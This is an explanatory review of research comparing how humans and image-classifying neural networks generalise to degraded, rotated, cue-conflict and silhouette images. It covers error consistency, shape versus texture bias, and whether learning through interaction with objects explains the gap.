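# How human and neural network vision generalise, and whether the difference comes from learning through interaction with objects

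## What is compared and what is in dispute

Object recognition is the ability to tell by sight what kind of thing is present, such as a mug or a cat. Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples, are now as accurate as people on clear photographs, and sometimes more accurate. People and networks often respond differently to unusual images, and a change to a photograph that people barely notice can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Vision scientists and machine-learning researchers have studied these differences since the early 2010s and disagree about their cause. One proposed cause is that most networks learn from collections of still photographs, whereas people learn about objects by handling them and moving around them.

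Most of the comparisons concern a fairly narrow skill, which Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) call core object recognition in their review of the evidence, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* It is the fast, seemingly effortless sorting of things into everyday categories such as cat, car or house. It does not include picking out one's own mug from a shelf of similar ones, or judging how far away the mug is.

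### How an image classifier learns

A neural network that classifies images gives each image a score for every category on a fixed list. The image is an array of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 numbers. The network turns these into scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer.

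The weights start out random, and training sets them. Suppose the network receives a photograph of a mug, and its raw scores for the only three categories are 2 for mug, 1 for bowl and 0 for teapot. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. This gives 0.67 for mug, 0.24 for bowl and 0.09 for teapot. A person has labelled the photograph "mug", so the program can compute an error, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss here is about 0.4, and it would be zero if the network had put all its probability on mug. The program then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If these shifts raise the score for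 mug to 3 and leave the others unchanged, the probability of mug rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. The program repeats this across the whole collection of labelled photographs, usually many times, searching for weights that make the average loss as small as possible. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Learning* calls this general recipe empirical risk minimisation.

The recipe makes no mention of handles, hollows or drinking. Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average loss will serve.

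Neural networks are very good at classifying new photographs of the kind they were trained on. Most of the research uses ImageNet, a collection that supplied 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories for a yearly contest. AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights, won the contest in 2012. Wichmann and Geirhos report that the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 16.4 per cent of 50,000 photographs not used in its training. The previous year's best program, which was not a deep neural network, had an error rate of 25.8 per cent by the same measure. Later networks brought the rate below 1 per cent.

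Two other kinds of training do not use hand-made labels. In self-supervised learning, the task comes from the data itself. A program might make two versions of one mug photograph, with different crops and colours, and adjust the weights until the network's internal numbers for the two versions are close together and those for other photographs are further away. Image-text training uses pictures and their captions from the web. One network processes the picture, another processes the caption, and training brings their internal numbers closer together for matching pairs. The resulting system needs no fixed list of categories. A user writes "a photo of a mug", "a photo of a bowl" and so on, and the program picks the phrase closest to the picture. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Both methods still learn from regularities in a collection that someone else put together.

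How a network's units connect is a separate choice from how it trains. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, each responding to some pattern in a small patch, and uses the same weights at every position. Without this sharing, as the textbook section *Convolutional Neural Networks* explains, a network would have to learn to recognise a cat in the bottom left of the picture separately from a cat in the top right. Because the filters are local, the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and at each layer forms weighted mixtures of all the lists. The mixing weights depend on the image itself, a mechanism called attention. The chapter *Transformers* presents it as an efficient way to share information across an image. Within a single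 layer, a patch that shows the mug's handle can affect how the network processes a distant patch that shows its rim. Each design therefore carries assumptions about images before training, which researchers call inductive biases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Generalisation means correct performance on inputs that were not in the training experience. Researchers usually estimate it by withholding a random selection of examples from training and counting the errors on them, as the textbook section *Generalization* describes. This tests whether a network performs well on new images of the same kind as its training images, called in-distribution images. For example, a test photograph might show a new mug on a new table, but in much the same style as the mug photographs in the training set.

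Networks can do worse than expected even on new images much like those they were trained on. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an attempt by other researchers to build a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as faithfully as they could. The networks' accuracy was 10 to 12 per cent lower on the new set. It is also unclear whether a second photograph of the same scene, taken from slightly to one side or in another season, should count as a new image.

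An out-of-distribution image differs systematically from the images a system learned from. For example, a photograph of a mug from directly below shows a disc with a stub at one side, a view that few photographers choose. A silhouette keeps the mug's outline and removes everything inside it. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a mug with the texture of cat fur. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes a widely used test suite with 17 sets of out-of-distribution images, including sketches, edge maps, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, and photographs altered by rotation, reduced contrast or added noise. In most of these sets, changing the picture doesn't change the right answer. The cat-fur mug is an exception because "mug" fits its shape and "cat" fits its texture, so it tests which of the two cues determines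 the system's answer.

An image is out-of-distribution only in relation to a particular training set, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that newer training sets have made some older tests obsolete. A blurred mug was new to a network trained on ImageNet, but LAION, a vast collection of captioned images from the web, already contains plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A network trained on LAION that recognises the blurred mug may therefore have learned about blur during training. To find images that would still be new, the team designed artificial distortions, one of which rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures in matching colours. They then estimated how far the older set of corrupted images and the new one each lie from LAION, using the statistics of the features that one network extracts from them. The distance was about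 40 for the older set and about 70 for the new one. This supports their choice of distortions, although the figures depend on which network extracts the features. Li and colleagues treat the distance as one of several indirect signs that the new images are out-of-distribution, since nobody has precisely defined where a collection like LAION ends.

The term is even harder to apply to people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that a person has no finite, controlled training set to compare an image with. Adults have seen shadows, cartoons and fogged windows, so a silhouette of a mug is much less new to them than to a network trained on photographs. Xu and colleagues propose ranking images by their effect on people instead. They take the fall in the log-odds of a correct answer, compared with undistorted photographs, and divide it by the spread of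 people's results on the undistorted ones. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale and makes comparisons between them fairer. However, the scale measures difficulty rather than novelty, and a very strange picture can still be easy to recognise.

Networks also make mistakes on images with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to alter a network's answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe a photograph of an elephant that a network labels correctly before the change and confidently labels as a clock after it. A person still sees an elephant and might take the change for a fault in the image. The mug from below is hard for a network because the camera is in an odd place, whereas a perturbed photograph of a mug shows an ordinary view with a change that an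 algorithm has tailored to the network's weights. Even so, the same change often fools other networks.

### Photograph collections and a child's experience

A typical training set is an unordered collection of still images, each with a label or a caption. Photographers chose the objects, angles and moments. Veerabadran and colleagues contrast this with human perception, which takes place in a three-dimensional, moving environment and can draw on several senses at once.

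A toddler finds a mug on the floor and turns it over. Her view of it changes smoothly, so she sees the side, the base and the hollow within seconds of each other, and they are plainly parts of one object. She feels the handle, and something may slosh inside. A parent may name the mug, but will more likely just tell her to be careful. She also chooses what to look at next, turning the base up again if it interests her.

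A learner can have some of these ingredients without the others. A camera on the toddler's head would record much the same sequence of views, and a microphone would record the speech. A network trained on the recording would get continuity, many angles and words without controlling any of them. This is passive multi-view learning, which means learning from changing views of objects or scenes that the learner did not choose or cause. Embodied learning means learning from the sensory results of one's own movements and handling of objects. Machine learning has a roughly similar distinction. According to *Introduction to Learning*, a program that learns from labelled or unlabelled examples is given its data, while one that learns by reinforcement, from a score for its outputs, usually has to collect its own.

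Networks have plenty of images to train on. Wichmann and Geirhos mention one trained on 3.6 billion images, which would take a person about 114 years to view at one per second without sleep.

### Three claims

Writers on the subject often frame the dispute as one between statistical patterns and concepts. A concept here is a stored representation that someone uses to recognise new instances of a kind and to infer their properties and uses. A person with a concept of a mug can name one in silhouette, and also expects it to hold coffee unless there is a hole in the bottom. Recognition tests measure only the naming. If a network answered "mug" to the photograph, the view from below, the silhouette and the shape in cat fur, it would have matched people on those four pictures, but that would not show whether it had anything like the concept.

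The arguments also tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that there is a gap between people and networks, that richer data would close it, and that only interaction with objects would close it.

Testing whether a gap exists requires behavioural experiments in which people and networks classify the same images under comparable conditions, with images that isolate a single cue, as the mug in cat fur does. "Gap" can mean lower accuracy or different mistakes, since a network may recognise as many silhouettes as people do and still fail on the ones that people find easy. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that a difference in performance may come from limits on how a system can express its knowledge, and that the underlying knowledge may be more alike than the answers suggest. Human sight, for instance, is sharp only near the centre of gaze, a limit that networks generally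 do not share. Any finding of a gap also applies only to the networks of its time. Wichmann and Geirhos judged the networks of 2023 inadequate as models of human recognition and described that verdict as a snapshot.

Researchers can test whether richer data would help by training networks of the same design on different material and comparing the results. For example, they might compare still photographs with video, or one view of each object with many. The claim that richer data would help is interesting only if "richer" means more than a larger amount of the same material. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that systematic biases in image collections do not usually disappear as the collections grow. For example, photographers often take portraits of animals with the background out of focus, and that blur is itself a clue that an animal is present. Adding more such portraits would not remove the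 clue, but adding pictures of the same animals from many sides and distances might.

The claim that only interaction would close the gap is much stronger, because it requires that the learner cause the changes it sees. The most direct evidence would come from comparing two learners that receive the same sensory input, when only one of them controls it. Natural experiments involving animals or people whose bodies or surroundings have restricted what they could see or do are also relevant. Networks that act in a simulated or real environment can provide evidence too, but outperforming networks trained on photographs would not show that interaction is necessary, because a learner that moves around normally gets more varied views, and a passive learner could be given the same views.

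Wichmann and Geirhos point out that one network's success at a task proves that networks can do it, while a failure shows only that this network, with its particular data and training method, did not. So a single passively trained network that matched people in every relevant respect would disprove the claim that interaction is necessary, but no number of failures by passive networks would prove it.

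A gap could also have a cause other than experience. Human infants are born with a highly structured brain, and Wichmann and Geirhos think that its inductive biases help people learn quickly and robustly from comparatively little data. If those biases explain most of the gap, a robot's network might still misidentify a mug's silhouette after the robot had spent all day turning mugs over.

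## People and networks tested on the same difficult images

The simplest way to look for a gap between people and networks is to show both the same pictures and compare their answers. The pictures have to be difficult because neither makes many mistakes on clear photographs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) did this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, and several later studies reuse their images or procedure.

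### Twelve ways to degrade a photograph

The team altered photographs from 16 everyday categories, including dog, chair, bottle and knife, in twelve ways. Two of the changes affected only colour. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the picture, removed everything except fine detail, rotated it, or added random speckle. The team applied most of the changes at several strengths to measure how accuracy changed as the picture got worse.

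Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of visual noise, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The brain passes signals both forwards and backwards through its visual areas, whereas the networks in this study passed them only forwards. Showing the picture briefly and then covering it with noise limits how much the backward signals can help, which makes the comparison fairer. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and the study had 82,880 trials in total.

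The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 categories, so the team added up a network's probabilities for all the breeds to get its probability for "dog".

People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly more accurate at low contrast, and much more accurate on blurred, speckled and rotated pictures. As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few. For example, ResNet-152 labelled almost every heavily speckled picture "bottle".

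To see whether training on degraded pictures would help, Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate copy of ResNet-50, a shallower relative of ResNet-152, on each kind of degradation. Each copy beat people by a wide margin on the kind it had trained on, but this training didn't help it with other kinds. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people. The team then trained networks on a mixture of degradations that left out only one of these two types of noise. These networks got between 11 and 14 per cent right on the missing type, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing and over 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise.

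People had never seen many of these distortions either, so it is possible to do well without practising on them. Even training on a mixture of distortions did not prepare a network for a new one, which counts against a simple version of the claim that richer data would help. However, these networks were trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet, and networks trained on much larger collections later did better.

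### Mistakes on the same images

Accuracy measures how many pictures an observer gets right, but not which ones. Suppose two observers see the same 100 pictures and each gets 80 right. One fails on 20 silhouettes and the other on 20 blurred photographs. Their accuracy is identical, but they are probably using different information.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this, called error consistency. It is how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The calculation starts with the observed agreement, which is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on many images even if they have nothing else in common, so the next step is to work out how much agreement to expect by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

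expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers who are each 80 per cent correct will, by chance, both be right on 64 per cent of images and both be wrong on 4 per cent, so their expected agreement is 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, kappa is 0.07 divided by 0.32, or about 0.22. In a set of 200 images, each would make 40 errors, and they would share 15 of them, compared with 8 expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and zero means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. In the earlier example, where one observer failed on silhouettes and the other on blurred photographs, the two agree on only 60 per cent of images, which gives a kappa of −0.25.

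The 2020 study compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks on silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images, where the shape counted as the correct answer. On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were, even when their designs differed a good deal. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

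The team also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, with feedback connections. It scored well at predicting neural activity in monkeys, but its kappa with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Feedback connections of this kind evidently do not guarantee human-like mistakes.

### Larger networks and larger training sets

All of these networks had trained on roughly a million photographs. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, added networks trained on up to 940 million. They tested 52 networks on the suite of 17 image sets mentioned earlier, which combines the twelve degradations from 2018 with five other sets, including sketches and silhouettes. They also collected 85,120 trials from 90 people. In 2018 different people had seen different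 pictures, so kappa could not be calculated between them. This time, several people saw the same pictures to make that possible.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy over the 17 sets | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
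| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| ResNeXt-101 (SWSL) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |

The best networks were now at least as accurate as people on most of the 17 image sets. The size of the training set affected accuracy more than any change in network design. Noisy Student was far more accurate than people, but its mistakes overlapped with theirs about as little as those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. CLIP's mistakes were the most similar to people's.

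These averages combine two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, more accurate networks made errors more like people's. On the other twelve sets, they did not. Accuracy and similarity of errors are therefore partly independent, and by 2021 larger training sets had narrowed the gap between networks and people much more in accuracy than in the errors they made.

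Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks share errors because they learn the same shortcuts, cues that happen to work on the training images. If so, changing the training images should alter a network's errors more than changing its design. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design, had a kappa of 0.68 when both were trained on ImageNet. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet pictures restyled as paintings, had a kappa of only 0.10. On silhouettes, the kappas for the two pairs were similar, at 0.71 and 0.67. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a network's mistakes depend heavily on its training images.

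Training without labels made much less difference. Eight self-supervised networks performed much like those trained with labels. Three of them were better on some distortions, but label-trained networks did equally well once they had trained on pictures altered in the same ways.

CLIP's success was harder to explain. The team used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this brought no real improvement. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 also did poorly on most of the unusual images, so training on captions was not enough. Li and colleagues' later worry about web collections applies to CLIP too. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP had probably seen plenty of greyscale and low-contrast images in training, but was unlikely to have seen cue-conflict images.

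### Objects in unusual poses

Most of these distortions change local details and leave the object in its usual position. A change of viewpoint rearranges the whole image, as happens when someone turns an object over by hand. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested changes of viewpoint with computer models of 51 objects, including a lawn mower, a folding chair and a parachute, on a blank background. Of their 147 pictures, 51 showed an object upright and 96 showed one rotated. The observer chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

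The study tested 24 people and five networks that worked from images alone. The networks had been among the most robust to unusual poses in an earlier comparison of 37. The people first saw each picture briefly, half of them for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds to answer.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
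|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as easily as upright ones, while the networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points. One of the networks, SWAG, scored only 70 per cent on rotated objects despite training on 3.6 billion images. The gap between people and networks, which had seemed to be closing in 2021, was still wide for rotated objects.

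When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to the networks' level, but they made different mistakes. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds. People were more likely to confuse a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, and the networks had no trouble with that image. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on details. This is closer to a hypothesis than a measurement, because they based it on looking through examples.

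People may need the extra time to gather more visual evidence, to send signals back through the visual areas, or to move their eyes across the parts of the object. The networks did a fixed amount of processing, so they had no equivalent of this extra time. This makes it harder to explain the difference between people and networks by experience alone. Someone who has handled chairs all her life has the same experience whether she sees an image for 40 milliseconds or much longer, but 40 milliseconds is often too short for her to recognise the chair. Experience could still matter if the extra processing uses what she learned by handling chairs.

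The choice of pictures put the networks at some disadvantage. The team had used another network, EfficientNet, to pick the poses, and it had got 45 of the 96 rotated pictures wrong. On the other 51, people were nearly perfect and the best of the five networks reached 82 per cent, so a smaller gap remained.

The team also gave the test to seven models that take both images and text, most of them released in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.5 per cent of the rotated objects right, GPT-4o got 84.8 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7 per cent, about the same as people with unlimited time. Gemini's score shows that a system can match people on this test without having handled the objects, though it doesn't show that Gemini has a person's concept of a lawn mower.

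### Which wrong answers they give

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They applied both measures to the 2021 data, using their scale of difficulty for people to group the images. They left out the hardest group, where people were guessing.

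The networks' ranking by agreement with people depended on the difficulty of the images. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. On harder ones the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people was close to zero. This may be because convolutional networks depend more on fine texture, which survives mild distortion but not severe distortion. The reversal is hidden in an average over all levels of difficulty, like the one in the 2021 study. Models trained on both images and text agreed well with people in both groups, though vision transformers agreed about as well on the harder images. No network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

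Observers can also mistake one category for another more often than the reverse. If an observer calls 10 per cent of dogs in noisy pictures cats but only 4 per cent of cats dogs, the difference of 6 percentage points is a directional confusion. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measured such differences for every pair of the 16 categories in the 2018 data. People showed a difference for 71 per cent of pairs, and networks for 54 per cent. Where there was a difference, it averaged about 4 percentage points for people and 14 for networks. ResNet-152's tendency to answer "bottle" is an extreme case, although the favoured category usually changed from one distortion to another.

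Training on noisy pictures removed the lopsidedness in the networks' confusions but did not make them as widespread as people's. Caglar and colleagues also checked 15 newer systems. Those with the most human-like errors by kappa, including CLIP, still differed clearly from people in the direction of their confusions. The finding that people's confusions are slight held for every person separately, so it is more secure than the number of lopsided pairs. That number includes any pair with a difference above zero, and more trials make differences easier to detect.

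### The effect of blurring the networks' input

People and networks may disagree partly because the optics of the eye blur an image slightly and the brain loses more of the fine detail when the view is brief. In the standard experiment, people see a small picture for 200 milliseconds, whereas a network receives every pixel at full precision.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test images with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps the coarse pattern. They gave these images to a large open-source version of CLIP without changing its weights, and its kappa with people on the 17 sets rose from 0.28 to 0.37. They report that this halved the remaining gap between the best networks' agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. Networks that other researchers had trained on blurred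 images, a method that parallels infants' blurry vision, had stayed below 0.2.

Imagen, a system built to generate pictures, had held the record with a kappa of 0.31. Its lead probably had little to do with learning to produce images rather than just classify them, although some researchers had given that explanation. Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which discards fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank pictures in the same way for their version of CLIP, its kappa rose to 0.35.

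The blur that worked best was close to a standard estimate of what human vision loses at such short exposures. This supports the idea that the network had been using detail in the unblurred images that people could not see. The evidence is weaker because the team chose the amount of blur using the same images on which they reported the improvement. Still, blurring a picture cannot give a network new knowledge of objects, so whatever part of the gap it closes was not due to a lack of concepts.

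### Whether more accurate networks are worse models of primate vision

For some years, the networks that classified photographs best were also the best at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual areas respond to pictures. Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that newer networks were more accurate on ImageNet but worse at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. If they are right, making networks more accurate may now make them less like a primate brain.

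Behavioural studies give only partial support. Among the 16 networks in *Beyond accuracy*, those that were more accurate on ImageNet made errors more like people's on silhouettes, no more like people's on edge drawings or cue-conflict images, and less like people's on ordinary photographs, on which only two people were tested. In the 2021 study, networks that were more accurate on difficult images made errors more like people's on only five of the 17 image sets. Xu and colleagues found that vision transformers made the least human-like errors on moderately difficult images, despite being accurate on clear ones.

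Some of this follows from how kappa is calculated. Suppose a person gets 80 per cent of the images right and a network gets 95 per cent. They would agree on 77 per cent of images by chance. Even if the network fails only on images that the person also fails on, they still disagree on 15 per cent of images, and kappa cannot exceed 0.35. Wolff and colleagues point out that a network can reach the highest possible kappa only if it is about as accurate as people. When a network outperforms people, as Noisy Student does, a low kappa is therefore partly due to its accuracy. This can't explain the results from the monkeys' neurons, which do not depend on kappa.

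### Performance, competence and mechanism

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should separate performance in a test from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. A person may fail to name a speckled chair because her eyes cannot pick up enough in 200 milliseconds, even though she knows what chairs look like. A network may fail because its list of permitted answers does not suit the question. Firestone recommended putting similar limits on both sides before drawing conclusions about the competence of either.

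In the experiments above on rotated objects, people were level with the image-only networks when they looked briefly and about 30 points ahead when they had longer. The short exposure in the studies from 2018 and 2021 was fair to networks that only pass signals forwards, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more time. The claim that the best networks exceed people on most of the 17 sets therefore applies only to people who saw each image briefly.

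The choice of images can also favour one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last step reduced human accuracy by 71 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy of computer vision programs on the same images by only 14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use visual features that the programs lack. But they had stopped cropping at the point where people failed. When other researchers stopped where a network failed, the network's accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's by a small amount. The two experiments did not select crops in quite the same way, but the reversal makes the original conclusion much less secure. The poses picked by EfficientNet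 raise the same concern.

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued more broadly that a network can predict people's answers or neural activity while working very differently. Many cues occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on fur and a person who relies on outline will both recognise a cat, and may both fail when the cat is half hidden. A good benchmark score therefore does not show which cue the network used. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to test models on experiments that vary one factor at a time, as psychologists do, and reported that networks failed to reproduce most of the known results from such experiments.

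Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for two systems to share a strategy. Two computer programs, for example, can sort a list by quite different methods and produce the same result every time. Error consistency is therefore better at ruling out a shared strategy than at establishing one. The low values for most networks count against them as models of people, but high values are less informative, as CLIP's directional confusions illustrate.

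Others accept much of the criticism but don't conclude that neural networks are the wrong kind of model. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) proposes better data and better learning algorithms as the remedy. This view has some support, since the ResNet-50's errors changed so much after it trained on restyled pictures. But that result doesn't show which data would make a network's errors like people's, or whether the network would have to collect the data by acting. People and networks also differ in their eyes, processing time, inborn structure and nearly everything they have seen, and comparing their answers doesn't control for any of these differences.

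## Experiments that separate shape from texture

Researchers test whether an observer relies on an object's shape or its texture by making pictures in which the two conflict or one is removed. These experiments produced the best-known account of how people and networks differ, which is that people recognise objects by shape and networks by texture. This account fits the networks of 2018 well but some recent ones rather badly.

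### How a cue-conflict test works

The standard cue-conflict images come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was typically a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture pictures showed many bottles packed together.

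The team combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses a network already trained to recognise objects. The network's responses to the object photograph record roughly what is where, and serve as a description of shape. The description of texture records which responses to the texture picture tend to occur together, wherever in the frame they occur. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image, step by step, until it fits both descriptions. Combining a cat with elephant skin gives a grey, wrinkled cat. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave this picture a 64 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its three most probable answers was a kind of cat.

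People saw the images under much the same conditions as the degraded photographs, and their instructions stated that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture, so it excludes answers that match neither. If a network gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 match the shape, 600 match the texture and 200 match neither, its shape bias is 200 divided by 800, or 25 per cent. A second network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 920 that match neither would also score 25 per cent, although it rarely recognises either. The score can also rise while a network gets worse at recognising shapes. If the first network's shape and texture answers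 both fell to 150, its shape bias would double to 50 per cent.

### Texture bias in networks trained on ImageNet

Before 2018, many researchers thought that convolutional networks recognised objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks developed a human-like sensitivity to shape when they learned to recognise objects. Tests with cue-conflict images gave a very different result.

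| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so each network could recognise every object and every texture separately. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. Those two results would have been weaker evidence by themselves, because a network trained on photographs may fail on silhouettes and drawings only because they are new to it, whereas cue-conflict images look more like photographs.

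A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. The team tested BagNet-9, a network that processes only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without using their arrangement. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs. To make texture useless, the team redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so a cat might have the brushwork of a seascape but keep most of its outline. When trained and tested on these stylised pictures, BagNet-9 scored only 10.0 per cent, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent.

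The ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. It was also more accurate than the standard version on every kind of distorted photograph except blurred ones, although it had not trained on any of the distortions. It classified ordinary photographs fairly well, with a top-five accuracy of 82.6 per cent, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached only 16.4 per cent on stylised pictures. The two networks had the same design, so the design alone cannot have caused the texture bias.

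A network with a stronger shape bias also makes more human-like errors on cue-conflict images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency for networks trained on different amounts of stylised material.

| Shape bias of the network | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

Part of this relationship comes from the scoring, which counts only the shape as correct. People scored just over 75 per cent and the standard ResNet-50 scored 18 per cent, a difference that by itself limits kappa to about 0.12. A network that chooses the shape more often can reach a higher kappa. The most shape-biased network preferred shape nearly as strongly as people did, but its kappa with people was only 0.195, compared with 0.331 between two people, so it still tended to make errors on different images.

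### The effect of cropping, colour and noise during training

Training on images restyled as paintings is an odd remedy for texture bias, because people learn to see without such images. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for causes of the bias in the ordinary training procedure.

They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One of their tests used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter serves as the shape and the small ones as the texture. The two differ only in size, so neither is easier in itself. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training time to learn the large letter.

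Shape bias depends partly on how photographs are prepared for training. Usually, the program cuts a random piece from the photograph at each step, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. A piece of a cat photograph might contain some fur and part of an ear, but not the cat's outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four network designs they tried, from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent for ResNet-50. They then distorted the colours of some training pictures, blurred them and added noise, and combined these changes with larger crops.

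| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

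Shape answers more than tripled, so this was a real improvement in the use of shape. Nearly 40 per cent of answers matched neither cue, both at the start and at the end. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent, but accuracy fell on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where texture is useful. For instance, ImageNet includes many dog breeds of similar shape, and a network may need the coat to tell them apart.

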